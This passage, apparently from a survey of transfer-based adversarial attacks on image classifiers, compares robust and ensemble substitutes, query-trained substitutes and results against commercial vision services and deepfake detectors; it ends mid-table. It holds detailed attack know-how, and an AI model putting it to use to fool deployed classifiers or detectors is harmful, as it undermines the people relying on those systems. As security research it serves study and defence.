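| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
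| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | ordinary | 21.7% | 67.1% | 73.4% |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | defended | 35.7% | 51.9% | 86.8% |

The studies agree that a robust substitute works better against defended victims, and the difference in the last row is very large. This suggests that a robust substitute might have fooled the adversarially trained victim in the 2026 benchmark much more often than the ordinary ResNet-50 did.

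Against ordinary victims, robust substitutes did much worse than ordinary ones in Fenaux's experiments and slightly better in Awad's. The attack budget probably explains much of this difference. A robust network resists small perturbations, so an attack with a small budget may fail even on the substitute. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on a robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. The examples fooled that network on only 32.2% of images and an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6%. With a robust Swin-B as the substitute and a budget of 16/255, PGD fooled four ordinary victims 78.5% of the time on average. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute and the same budget, it averaged only 6.2% on the three victims with other architectures.

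Those experiments changed both the substitute and the budget. The ImageNette results from Zhang and colleagues don't have that complication, and they also suggest that adversarial training helps more at a larger budget. It raised success on VGG-16 by 3.5 points at 4/255 and by 34.8 points at 16/255.

The amount of robustness also matters. Awad's substitutes were trained against perturbations of 2/255. Fenaux's ImageNet models came from RobustBench, which evaluates defended models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so most of them were probably trained against larger perturbations than Awad's. In Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments, the substitutes were only slightly robust, and their examples fooled an ordinary VGG-16 on 82.7% of images at 8/255. In Fenaux's tests at the same budget, defended substitutes produced an error rate of at most 33% on ordinary CIFAR-10 victims with eight of the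 nine attacks. This drop would be expected if Fenaux's substitutes were well past the level of robustness at which transfer peaks, although the victims and attacks also differed.

The ninth attack, LGV, is an exception. It continues training the substitute at a high learning rate, then attacks the resulting networks. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 substitute, LGV produced an error rate of 95.5% on ordinary victims. Fenaux and colleagues think that the extra training removes the substitute's robustness. If so, the substitute's robust weights limited transfer, not its architecture.

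Awad's 6.3-point advantage on ordinary victims varied between pairings. The ordinary version of a substitute was better in five of the 32 pairings, and four of these paired closely related networks, such as DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201 and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base. An attack that exploits the substitute's peculiarities can still succeed when the victim shares many of them. The largest gains were against ViT-B/16, whose average accuracy after the attack fell from 52.4% to 34.7% when the three CNN substitutes were adversarially trained.

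Another weakness of the comparison is that Awad and colleagues trained the robust CNNs themselves, without extra augmentation, but downloaded ready-made weights for the ordinary ones. If the downloaded networks were trained with strong augmentation, some of the apparent benefit of robustness could come from leaving that augmentation out. The researchers instead attribute the benefit to more meaningful features. In heatmaps of an ostrich photograph, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. These heatmaps illustrate the idea but don't show whether the benefit comes from the features, from smoothness or from the difference in augmentation.

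Wang, Zheng and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the results at 16/255. A perturbation that large may damage the object in the image enough to confuse many networks, even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend 4/255 as the main test for untargeted attacks. The budget alone cannot explain the results, since PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget but fooled few victims. A robust substitute might still produce broad, visible changes that do more general damage. Such damage is a weaker explanation for the targeted results by Springer and colleagues, where 33.4% of the examples made a ViT output one particular label out of 1,000.

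At 4/255, similar training helped transfer to a robust network more than an identical architecture did. PGD examples from a robust Swin-B fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 7.0% of images, compared with 0.4% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. An attack with full access to the robust ResNet-50 succeeded on only 32.2% of images, so the Swin-B examples achieved about a fifth of that rate.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

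Whether architecture or training matters more can also depend on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. There was one network for every combination of six architectures (three CNNs and three transformers), two kinds of pre-training (ImageNet photographs or face recognition) and five sets of training images. They used each network as a substitute to attack each of the others, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of substitute and victim.

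The researchers used two attacks, each with a budget of 8/255, to alter 2,000 manipulated images so that the substitute would classify them as real. One was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, pushes an image past the substitute's decision threshold by a set margin, averaging each gradient over ten copies of the image with small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both attacks fooled the substitute more than 99.7% of the time, but average black-box success was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. These rates count only images that the victim had classified correctly.

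To isolate one property, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that were alike in the others. For example, when they measured the effect of a shared architecture, they held the pre-training and training images of both substitute and victim fixed. The table gives the average increase in success when the two detectors share a property:

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
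| Same architecture | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Same kind of pre-training | +9.4 points | +21.3 points |
| Same training images | +3.2 points | +19.0 points |
| Both CNNs or both transformers, but different architectures | +3.7 points | +7.1 points |

The best substitute for AutoAttack would have the victim's exact architecture, whereas shared pre-training and training images mattered more for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between networks, though they did not measure gradients or internal features. The random transformations in CW-EOT may partly explain this, since they make a perturbation depend less on exactly how one architecture processes each pixel.

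Transfer improved much more when the substitute and target had exactly the same architecture than when they only belonged to the same broad family. Some of that benefit may come from shared starting weights, as with Mahmood's copies of pre-trained models.

Pre-training had a large effect in the detector study, whereas in Mahmood's ImageNet results, adversarial examples transferred badly between BiTs and ViTs even though both were pre-trained on the same photographs. But the alternative pre-training in the detector study was for a different task, which probably changes a network's features more than the choice between two collections of everyday photographs. The detectors also have only two outputs, and the researchers trained each combination once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

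## Attacking several substitutes at once

Adversarial examples computed on one substitute depend on its peculiarities, including some that come from chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares two substitutes that differ only in their random training weights, and reports noticeable differences in how well their adversarial examples transfer to 100 victims. Computing one perturbation on several substitutes reduces this dependence. With four substitutes, a change that raises the loss of only one adds a quarter as much to the average loss as a change that raises all four by the same amount. The perturbation's size is limited, so the attack uses more of it for changes that work on all the substitutes.

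A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose that all gradients have length 1 and any two have the same alignment ρ. If the attacker follows the average gradient of T substitutes, then

alignment with each substitute = √((1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T)

alignment with an unseen victim = √T · ρ / √(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.141, the alignment that Zhang and colleagues measured between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, the formulas give:

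| Substitutes | Alignment with each substitute | Alignment with an unseen victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

As substitutes are added, the substitute column falls toward √ρ, or 0.38, and the victim column rises toward it, so the difference between them shrinks. These values depend on the victim resembling the substitutes as much as the substitutes resemble each other, which is doubtful when the substitutes are all CNNs and the victim is a ViT. If the victim's alignment with each substitute were only 0.02, attacking four substitutes at once would raise it to 0.034, and no number of substitutes could raise it above 0.053.

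*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) proves a bound on transfer error that tightens as the substitutes become more numerous, simpler and less dependent on each other. The proof relies on a similar assumption, that the substitutes and victim come from the same distribution of accurate models.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, introduced the ensemble attack and averaged the networks' probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, Dong's group then added two alternatives, averaging the logits and averaging the losses. With weights αᵢ that add up to one, an untargeted attack maximises one of these:

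probabilities: −log Σ αᵢ pᵢ(y | x)

logits: −log softmax(Σ αᵢ zᵢ(x))ᵧ

losses: −Σ αᵢ log pᵢ(y | x)

Here pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the true label y, and zᵢ is its list of logits.

The three can lead to different perturbations. Take two networks with two labels and an image of two pixels. Network A's logit for the true label is 4 higher than for the wrong one, a margin that corresponds to a probability of 98.2%. Network B's margin is 1, or 73.1%. Changing the two brightness values by d₁ and d₂ adds 30d₁ − 50d₂ to A's margin and 30d₁ + 30d₂ to B's. A network is fooled when its margin falls below zero. With equal weights and a budget of 0.1, one sign step gives:

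| What the attacker averages | Slopes of the combined loss | Change to the pixels | A's new margin | B's new margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | −4.30, −3.58 | −0.1, −0.1 | 6 | −5 |
| Probabilities | −3.75, −2.93 | −0.1, −0.1 | 6 | −5 |
| Logits | −2.28, +0.76 | −0.1, +0.1 | −4 | 1 |

When the attacker averages the two networks' losses, a change in B's margin affects the average 15 times as much as the same change in A's, because A is confident and the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat for a confident network. The step fools B and makes A more confident. At the new point, B's margin has about 400 times as much effect as A's, so further steps would keep attacking B, which is already fooled.

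Averaging probabilities is almost as one-sided at first, with a ratio of 11, but the ratio drops to 2.7 after the step. This average multiplies each network's loss gradient by the probability the network still gives the true label, so a fooled network has less weight. Averaging logits does not weight the networks by confidence, and A's steeper slope at the second pixel determines the direction.

None of the three steps fools both networks, but a change of (−0.1, +0.04) would, with margins of −1 and −0.8. Finding that change requires smaller steps and a rule that shifts weight towards whichever network still classifies the input correctly.

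### The first ensemble results on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues (2016) used three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They chose target labels far in meaning from the true ones. Each network in turn was the victim, and the other four were the substitutes. The table compares this with attacks that used just one of the four:

| Victim | Targeted, one substitute | Targeted, four | Untargeted, one substitute | Untargeted, four |
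|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 61–81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 62–87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 66–83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 79–81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 82–95% | 95% |

These were the first targeted attacks on ImageNet networks to transfer in large numbers. Their perturbations were large by current standards, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 brightness levels, whereas a budget of 16/255 allows at most 16. In the single-substitute attacks the change was about 23 levels, but enlarging it did not help the target labels transfer. The untargeted ensemble attacks transferred better than the single-substitute ones even though their changes were smaller, at about 17 levels.

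Targeted success was highest on the three ResNets, each of which had two close relatives among the substitutes. GoogLeNet had none and was the hardest to fool with a target label, although it was often the easiest to fool without one. The substitutes gave the target label between 63% and 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues (2016) point out that the objective does not directly require each network to give that label.

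They also found that the five networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to each other, which they suggest is why untargeted one-step attacks on the ensemble left some images correctly labelled. The average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each of them, so a step along it gains half as much on each network as an equal step along that network's own gradient. Targeted one-step attacks on the ensemble transferred no better than those on one network. Their explanation is that moving an image along a single direction produces only a few different labels, which seldom include the target.

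### Four CNNs in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment under their standard conditions, using ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as substitutes and MI-FGSM as the underlying attack. The last column shows results for MBA (More Bayesian Attack), which samples many variants of a substitute's weights.

| Victim | ResNet-50 alone | Four CNNs | MBA |
|---|---|---|---|
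| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% | 53.7% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% | 60.7% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% | 87.3% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% | 82.1% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 63.0% | 90.8% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| AT | 40.6% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| RS | 27.4% | 31.4% | 36.7% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 20.6% | 24.8% |

Attacking four CNNs at once more than doubles success on the attention-based victims, even though none of the added networks uses attention. The gap between white-box success and success on the ViT narrows from 85.4 to 67.5 points, with white-box success averaged over the four substitutes. Average success over the nine victims in the table rises from 27.7% to 52.2%. The benchmark's own averages, 38.3% for the single substitute and 66.8% for the four, exaggerate the improvement because they include three former victims that are now substitutes, which the attack fools almost every time.

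Some of this improvement could come from one better substitute rather than from combining four. The benchmark has no MI-FGSM results for VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 or Inception-v3 alone, and ResNet-50 may be a poor substitute if its newer weights were trained with strong augmentation. A better attack can also make up for using fewer substitutes. VMI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 alone fooled the ViT 31.9% of the time, about as often as MI-FGSM examples made on all four networks.

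Several newer ensemble attacks are designed to prevent one network from dominating. AdaEA adjusts the weights during the attack, SVRE corrects the average gradient for differences between networks, and SMER learns the weights by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that these methods do better. On the ViT, plain averaging scored 32.2%, AdaEA 32.1%, SVRE 31.5% and SMER 33.0%. CWA, which looks for flat regions where the networks' best solutions lie close together, scored only 23.9%.

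The benchmark may also be wrong about which substitutes MBA used. The table's caption lists all four CNNs as substitutes for every attack, yet Ghost, which creates variants by randomly disabling parts of a network, fooled VGG-16 on only 77.4% of images and Inception-v3 on 51.6%. An attack with full access to those networks should do far better, so the Ghost examples probably came from ResNet-50 alone. The same may be true of MBA, whose inventors designed it to work with a single architecture. If so, MBA's 53.7% would be evidence that attacking many variants of one network works better than attacking four different networks.

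### Number or diversity

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, introduced MBA and made that comparison directly. In its simplest form, the attack draws new weights at every step from a bell curve around the trained ones:

w ~ N(ŵ, σ²I)

where ŵ is the trained set of weights and σ is the size of the random changes. Before the attack, they fine-tune the network so that it stays accurate under such changes. The full method also estimates how much each weight varies during fine-tuning and adds that variation to the bell curve.

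On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, adversarial examples made with MBA on variants of one ResNet-50 fooled seven other CNNs 92.2% of the time on average. A plain ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception-v3, MobileNet and MNASNet reached 46.6%, and the same four with SVRE reached 57.5%. Adding MobileNet to MBA's ResNet-50 raised success by only about one percentage point. Variety of architecture seems to matter little here, though all seven victims were CNNs, and success was already so high that a second architecture had little room to help.

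Fine-tuning accounts for much of MBA's advantage. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255 and I-FGSM, average success from a ResNet-18 rose in three stages:

| Substitute | Average success on six victims |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.1% |
| Random variants, no fine-tuning | 57.4% |
| Random variants, with fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| The same, with estimated variation | 83.4% |

Sampling alone added 14 points and fine-tuning another 22. The fine-tuning minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights, which is essentially what sharpness-aware minimisation does. That method considerably improved single substitutes in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The four architectures in the ImageNet comparison had no such fine-tuning, so the comparison between variants and architectures is also one between better-trained substitutes and ordinary ones.

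Other researchers also create varied substitutes from a few networks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) uses versions of a network saved during one training run, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) alters each ViT by dropping attention heads, rescaling attention scores and mixing features.

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) distinguishes the number of substitutes used in the whole attack from the number used at each step. With MI-FGSM, using four substitutes at every step fooled eight victims 45.2% of the time on average, compared with 40.6% for a plain ensemble of three. Using a varying selection of three of the four at each step also gave 45.2%, and using two gave 44.4%. On ViT-B, the rates were 29.9%, 27.1%, 29.9% and 29.7%, in the same order. Evidently, the substitutes don't all need to contribute at every step, perhaps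 because momentum carries earlier gradients forward. Using two at a time also cut the running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes.

The largest test of number is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They drew random sets of 1 to 64 substitutes from 26 kinds of network, including several transformers, and attacked seven others, among them Swin and ConvNeXt models. The attacks were targeted, with 100 images, five target labels, 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. Success followed

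success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of substitutes, and α and C depend on the victim and the target label. Under this formula, each doubling adds the same number of points, so going from 32 to 64 networks gains no more than going from one to two. The averaged squared errors of the fit, between 0.0023 and 0.0040, correspond to typical misses of about 5 to 6 points.

The line can't continue indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues (2024) had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to keep success below 100%. Using more substitutes also made attacks more successful against defences. Targeted success against DiffPure rose by more than 30 percentage points, even though all the substitutes had ordinary training.

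This experiment does not separate the effect of the number of substitutes from the effect of their diversity. A random set of 64 networks contains more architectures than a set of four, and is more likely to include one that resembles the victim. With small sets, success varied widely depending on which networks were drawn. A cleaner test would first add networks from a single family, then vary the mix of families while keeping the number of networks fixed.

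With plain averaging, MI-FGSM's gradient shrank towards zero as the number of substitutes rose to 30, which Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute to conflicts between the substitutes' gradients. A small gradient alone should not stop the attack, because MI-FGSM rescales it and uses only its sign. But when most of the gradients cancel, the signs may depend on small remainders. MI-FGSM still improved with more substitutes, though it did worse than SVRE and CWA. CWA may have done poorly in the 2026 benchmark because it used only four networks, where conflicts are milder, or only ten steps.

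Attacking more substitutes does not guarantee transfer to an unfamiliar victim model. In *TransferBench*, Brau et al. (2025) tested ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings. Contrary to earlier claims, using the victim's outputs to refine the attack helped little or not at all.

### Do shared perturbations exist?

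A low transfer rate from CNNs to ViTs could mean that few small perturbations fool both. It could also mean that many do, but that an attack on a CNN seldom finds them. Mahmood and colleagues provide evidence on this with an attack on a defence that picks either a ViT or a Big Transfer model (BiT) at random to classify each image. Their self-attention blended gradient attack, SAGA, has full access to both. At each step it follows the sign of

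G = α_B · ∇J_B(x′) + α_V · φ ⊙ ∇J_V(x′)

where B is the BiT and V is the ViT. The map φ comes from the ViT's attention weights and rescales its gradient pixel by pixel (⊙). The weights α_B and α_V keep either network from dominating.

SAGA succeeded 74.0%, 84.4% and 91.8% of the time on three datasets against a defence that chooses between two networks. If the defence chooses each network half the time, its error rate r is the average of the two networks' error rates. SAGA must then fool both networks on at least a fraction 2r − 1 of the images, which is 48.0%, 68.8% and 83.6%. Perturbations that fool both a convolutional network and a transformer are therefore common within the usual perturbation budgets.

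An attack on one network can also succeed well over 50% of the time against a random choice between two. On CIFAR-10, examples from BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time, but examples from ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-50x1 42.5% of the time. Against a random choice between these networks, the two attacks would therefore succeed at most 53% and 71% of the time, respectively. SAGA's 74.0% is only slightly above 71%, but its 84.4% and 91.8% are well above what either network's examples would achieve on any of the three datasets.

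Many perturbations can fool several networks at once even if the networks' gradients are unrelated. When two gradients of equal length are perpendicular, a step in the direction halfway between them raises each network's loss by 71% as much as a white-box step of the same size. With T such gradients, the fraction is 1/√T. White-box PGD fools an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a budget of about 2/255, so a budget of 16/255, which is eight times as large, could in principle fool 64 networks with perpendicular gradients. This calculation assumes the losses are linear, which they are not over that distance, but it shows that the budget leaves room to attack many networks at once.

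To use that room, the attacker needs each network's gradient. Averaging the gradients of 64 CNNs does not help against a ViT whose gradient is perpendicular to all of theirs. A plain attack on one CNN lacks information about which of the many perturbations that fool the CNN would also fool the ViT. SAGA gets this information from the ViT itself. OPS fooled the benchmark's ViT on nine in ten images without information from the ViT, so the attacker can recover much of what is missing by sampling how a single CNN responds to altered images.

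## What transfer achieves against systems in service

In laboratory tests of transfer, the substitute and the victim usually share a list of labels and use similar training photographs and image sizes. An attacker facing a commercial image service knows none of these. The operator may train on private photographs, resize every upload, and return several labels from its own list. A high success rate between two public networks may therefore not carry over to the service. The service could still be vulnerable if that rate is low, because anyone who can use it can also learn from its replies.

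### Substitutes trained on the victim's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues sent images to the victim, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute network on these pairs. They then carried out an ordinary transfer attack. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) calls such a victim an oracle, a term from cryptography for a system that an adversary can query freely without seeing inside it.

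A public model is trained on its own data with its own list of labels, so its boundary between two kinds of object may differ from the victim's. A substitute trained on the victim's answers learns the victim's labels, including the wrong ones. It also picks up some effects of the victim's preprocessing, because the answers come from the whole service and not just the network inside it. Training such a substitute takes many queries, which the operator can count and limit.

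*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, extended the method to victims that are not neural networks, such as support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The substitutes matched the labels of many kinds of victim more than 80% of the time, and the researchers also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. But a substitute that matches a victim's labels may not have similar gradients, because a label only shows which side of a boundary an image is on.

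The choice of queries therefore matters. An accurate victim mostly returns the true labels of ordinary photographs, which an attacker could have taken from a public dataset. Answers about images close to a boundary are more informative. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, build a separate substitute for each image they attack:

1. Draw 10,000 other images, keep the 299 most similar to the one under attack, and ask the victim to label all 300.
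2. Train the substitute on these answers.
3. Run MI-FGSM on the substitute and submit the result to the victim.
4. If it fails, add it to the training set with the victim's answer, shrink the search area around it, and return to step 2.

The radius of the new search area is t · ‖zⱼ − zⱼ₋₁‖∞, where zⱼ is the latest failed example, zⱼ₋₁ is the one before it, and t is a number between 0 and 1. If t is 0.5 and the last two examples differed by up to 8 brightness levels, the next example may differ from the latest by at most 4 levels, and the one after that may differ from its predecessor by at most 2.

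Chistyakova and Pautov claim that this procedure is guaranteed to find an adversarial example for the victim within a fixed number of rounds. The guarantee assumes that the substitute reproduces every recorded answer with a minimum margin of confidence, and that the attack on the substitute finds an example in each round. The second assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the area shrinks, because the substitute has just been trained to assign the true label to the image at the area's centre.

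Other attackers query the target system directly and need no substitute. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) covers attackers who can send only a limited number of queries, see only part of the output, or see only labels, and it demonstrates targeted adversarial examples against Google Cloud Vision. Low transfer from public models does not protect a system against these attacks.

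### Four commercial image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured transfer to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. Their main substitutes were 18 ResNets, which varied in depth (three levels), pre-training (with or without) and training images (original, augmented or adversarial). They added an Inception-v3 and a VGG-16, and combined each of the 20 networks with nine attacks to make 180 settings. They trained the substitutes on roughly 4,000 photographs from only ten ImageNet classes, and attacked 200 images in every setting.

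To judge whether an attack had succeeded, Mao and colleagues listed by hand the acceptable labels for each class on each service. Checking only the top label would have counted some correct responses as mistakes. For a photograph of a baseball, for example, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. They ignored labels below a confidence of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. An untargeted attack succeeds if no acceptable label remains. For a targeted attack to succeed, the response must contain the wrong label that the substitute gave, even if it also contains the correct one.

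The first two columns of results average over all the ResNet settings. The last column comes from a separate experiment with random noise.

| Service | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Untargeted success of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

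These are raw rates, so they may include images that the services would misclassify even without an attack. Mao and colleagues also warn against using the rates to rank the services, since the results depend on the chosen classes, label lists and thresholds.

The noise experiment changed every brightness value at random by plus or minus 0.1, about 25 levels out of 255. It tried up to 1,000 patterns per picture, stopping when one fooled the substitute. This noise did better than the average attack on all four services. It also did better than FGSM, one of the two best attacks for untargeted success. If FGSM's advantage over other attacks is the same on every service, the regression implies FGSM success rates of about 31% on Google, 27% on Baidu, 15% on AWS and 14% on Alibaba. Much of the measured success may therefore come from general damage to the picture rather than from a weakness that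 the service shares with the substitute.

Mao and colleagues conclude instead that the length of the perturbation matters more than the largest change to any one pixel. The correlation with untargeted success was above 0.8 for length and at most 0.41 for the largest change. Both interpretations are consistent with the poor results of BLB, CW2 and DeepFool, three attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the substitute, because such a perturbation is short and moves the image only just past the substitute's decision boundary.

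### Laboratory findings that did not hold

As in earlier work, FGSM transferred better than PGD against real services, by 7 points on average in the object-recognition task. Several other earlier findings did not hold or needed revision.

An earlier study found that adversarial examples made on VGG networks transfer widely, while most examples made on other networks transfer only within the same architecture family. On the four services, no architecture was consistently the best for making examples that transfer.

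**Depth.** Simpler substitutes did not generally do better. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked equally well as substitutes for object recognition, but the 18-layer one worked best against the three services that were tested on classifying faces as male or female. VGG-16 beat VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 by about 8 points. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence for an ideal depth, but the other three VGGs performed alike, so the result could also be due to something peculiar to the particular VGG-16 weights used.

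Pre-trained substitutes were about 5% more accurate, but untargeted attacks made with them succeeded 1.8 points less often and targeted attacks 2.0 points more often. If pre-training simply made the substitute more like the victim, both rates should have risen. In the face task, pre-training raised success by 1.9 points for images of women and 1.3 points for images of men.

Laboratory work by Weng's group had suggested that targeted adversarial examples transfer better as the substitute's logit for the wrong label rises further above the next-highest logit. When Mao and colleagues tested systems in service, this gap explained little of the success, but the corresponding gap in probabilities predicted it well. Weng's group had followed the same network through an attack, which kept the scale of the logits fixed, whereas Mao and colleagues pooled examples from many networks, whose logits have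 no common scale. If a network with two labels gives them logits of 4 and 2, doubling both raises the logit gap from 2 to 4 but the probability gap only from 0.76 to 0.96.

Differences between the tests may explain why the success rates in the table seem to contradict Liu et al.'s 2016 finding that targeted examples from a single network almost never transfer. Liu et al. chose distant target labels in advance, whereas here the target is whatever wrong label the substitute gave, and the service may return it alongside the correct label.

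Differences between services explained 64.5% of the variation in untargeted success, and the choice of attack explained another 24%. Pre-training and the substitute's training data together explained about 1%. Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good substitute takes trial and error.

### Better substitutes on three services

Zhang and colleagues disputed that conclusion. Using the same evaluation code, they submitted their ImageNette examples to AWS, Baidu and Alibaba. The table shows untargeted success at a budget of 16/255, smaller than the 0.1 in the noise experiment.

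| Training of the substitute | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 10.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Ordinary | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Adversarial, training budget 1 | 24.0% | 60.4% | 82.6% |
| Adversarial, training budget 5 | 16.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% |
| SAM and gradient penalty | 28.4% | 63.8% | 93.4% |

The substitutes rank in much the same order as in the laboratory, and the one trained with both SAM and a gradient penalty does best on all three services. The success rates carry over much less well. Adversarial examples from that substitute fooled a local VGG-16 on 98.1% of images and AWS on 28.4%.

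The direction of the perturbation must matter on Alibaba. Every row has the same budget and attack, so general damage from noise cannot easily explain the spread. But on AWS at 8/255, all the substitutes scored between 7.8% and 11.4%, which suggests that ordinary mistakes make up most of those rates.

The disagreement over training may arise because Mao and colleagues averaged its effect over nine attacks. Three of those attacks barely transfer from any substitute, so including them would lower the average even if training had a large effect on the other six. Their adversarially trained networks may also have been more robust than is useful in a substitute, or their small training set may have left all the substitutes too weak for differences in training to show.

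With the ordinary substitute, AWS returned the target label for 23.8% of images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 but lost the correct label for only 13.4%. Halving the budget reduced the targeted rate by less than one percentage point, so that rate probably includes many images for which AWS would have listed the target label without the attack.

### Public encoders and multimodal models

Neither study covers commercial multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in sentences. Calculating a success rate for these models requires a new definition of when a description counts as wrong, so the rates for labelling services don't directly apply.

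Some evidence concerns the image encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers for the rest of the system. Adversarial examples from Springer's slightly robust ResNet-50 transferred to CLIP, a public image encoder. Shared pre-training also increased transfer between the deepfake detectors. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on a pre-trained encoder still worked on models fine-tuned from it, and they count public pre-trained weights as part of the threat to a secret model.

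A multimodal service built on a public encoder could therefore be easier to attack than expected for a privately trained system. But an operator may use a private encoder or alter the image before encoding it, and the language model may still answer correctly when the encoder misrepresents part of the image.

### Average success and the best substitute

Mao and colleagues describe their averages over settings as the prospects of an inexperienced attacker, who chooses a setting at random. On Alibaba, that attacker succeeded 6.4% of the time, while the best substitute in the later study reached 93.4%. The two studies differ in several ways, but a single average is a poor guide to what a better-prepared attacker can do.

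Three different quantities can describe a victim's exposure to a set of substitutes:

- the average success over all substitutes
- the success of the best single substitute
- the share of images for which at least one substitute works.

Suppose an attacker has ten images and three substitutes. Adversarial examples made with the first substitute fool the victim on images 1 and 2, those made with the second on images 3 and 4, and those made with the third on images 5, 6 and 7. The average success rate is 23%, the best substitute's rate is 30%, and at least one substitute works on 70% of the images.

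Mamede and colleagues computed the average and the per-image figure for their detectors. The strict version in the table excludes every substitute that has the victim's exact architecture or was trained on all of the victim's manipulated images.

| Attack | Average over substitutes | Best per image, any other detector | Best per image, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 7.2% | 91.9% | 29.7% |
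| CW-EOT | 19.5% | 90.0% | 62.6% |
| Either | – | 96.4% | 64.5% |

The per-image figures are upper bounds. An attacker doesn't know in advance which of an image's many versions will work, and has to send several to the victim to find out. The per-image figure is more relevant when an operator allows repeated attempts, but it overstates the danger when a single failure leads to a ban, because the attacker then has to commit to one substitute.

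### A random choice between two models

Mahmood and colleagues designed a defence that chooses at random between a ViT-L-16 and a large BiT, because adversarial examples transfer poorly between the two. On clean images it was as accurate as a strong single model, with 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on ImageNet.

The first test of the defence used RayS, an attack that relies only on the victim's labels, with 10,000 queries per image. The random choice raised robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system still labels correctly, by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Since accuracy can't start below zero, robust accuracy with the defence was at least as high as these gains. Part of the gain may come from the randomness, because the same image can receive two different labels, which can mislead a search that relies on them.

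The second attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training data, labelled it with the defence's outputs, and trained a ViT-B-32 on the labelled data. The defence's robust accuracy against this attacker was 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single model's.

The same paper's transfer rates suggest that an attacker could do better. The last column below is 100% minus the average of the two success rates, for substitutes trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels:

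| Substitute | Success on ViT-L-16 | Success on BiT-101x3 | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
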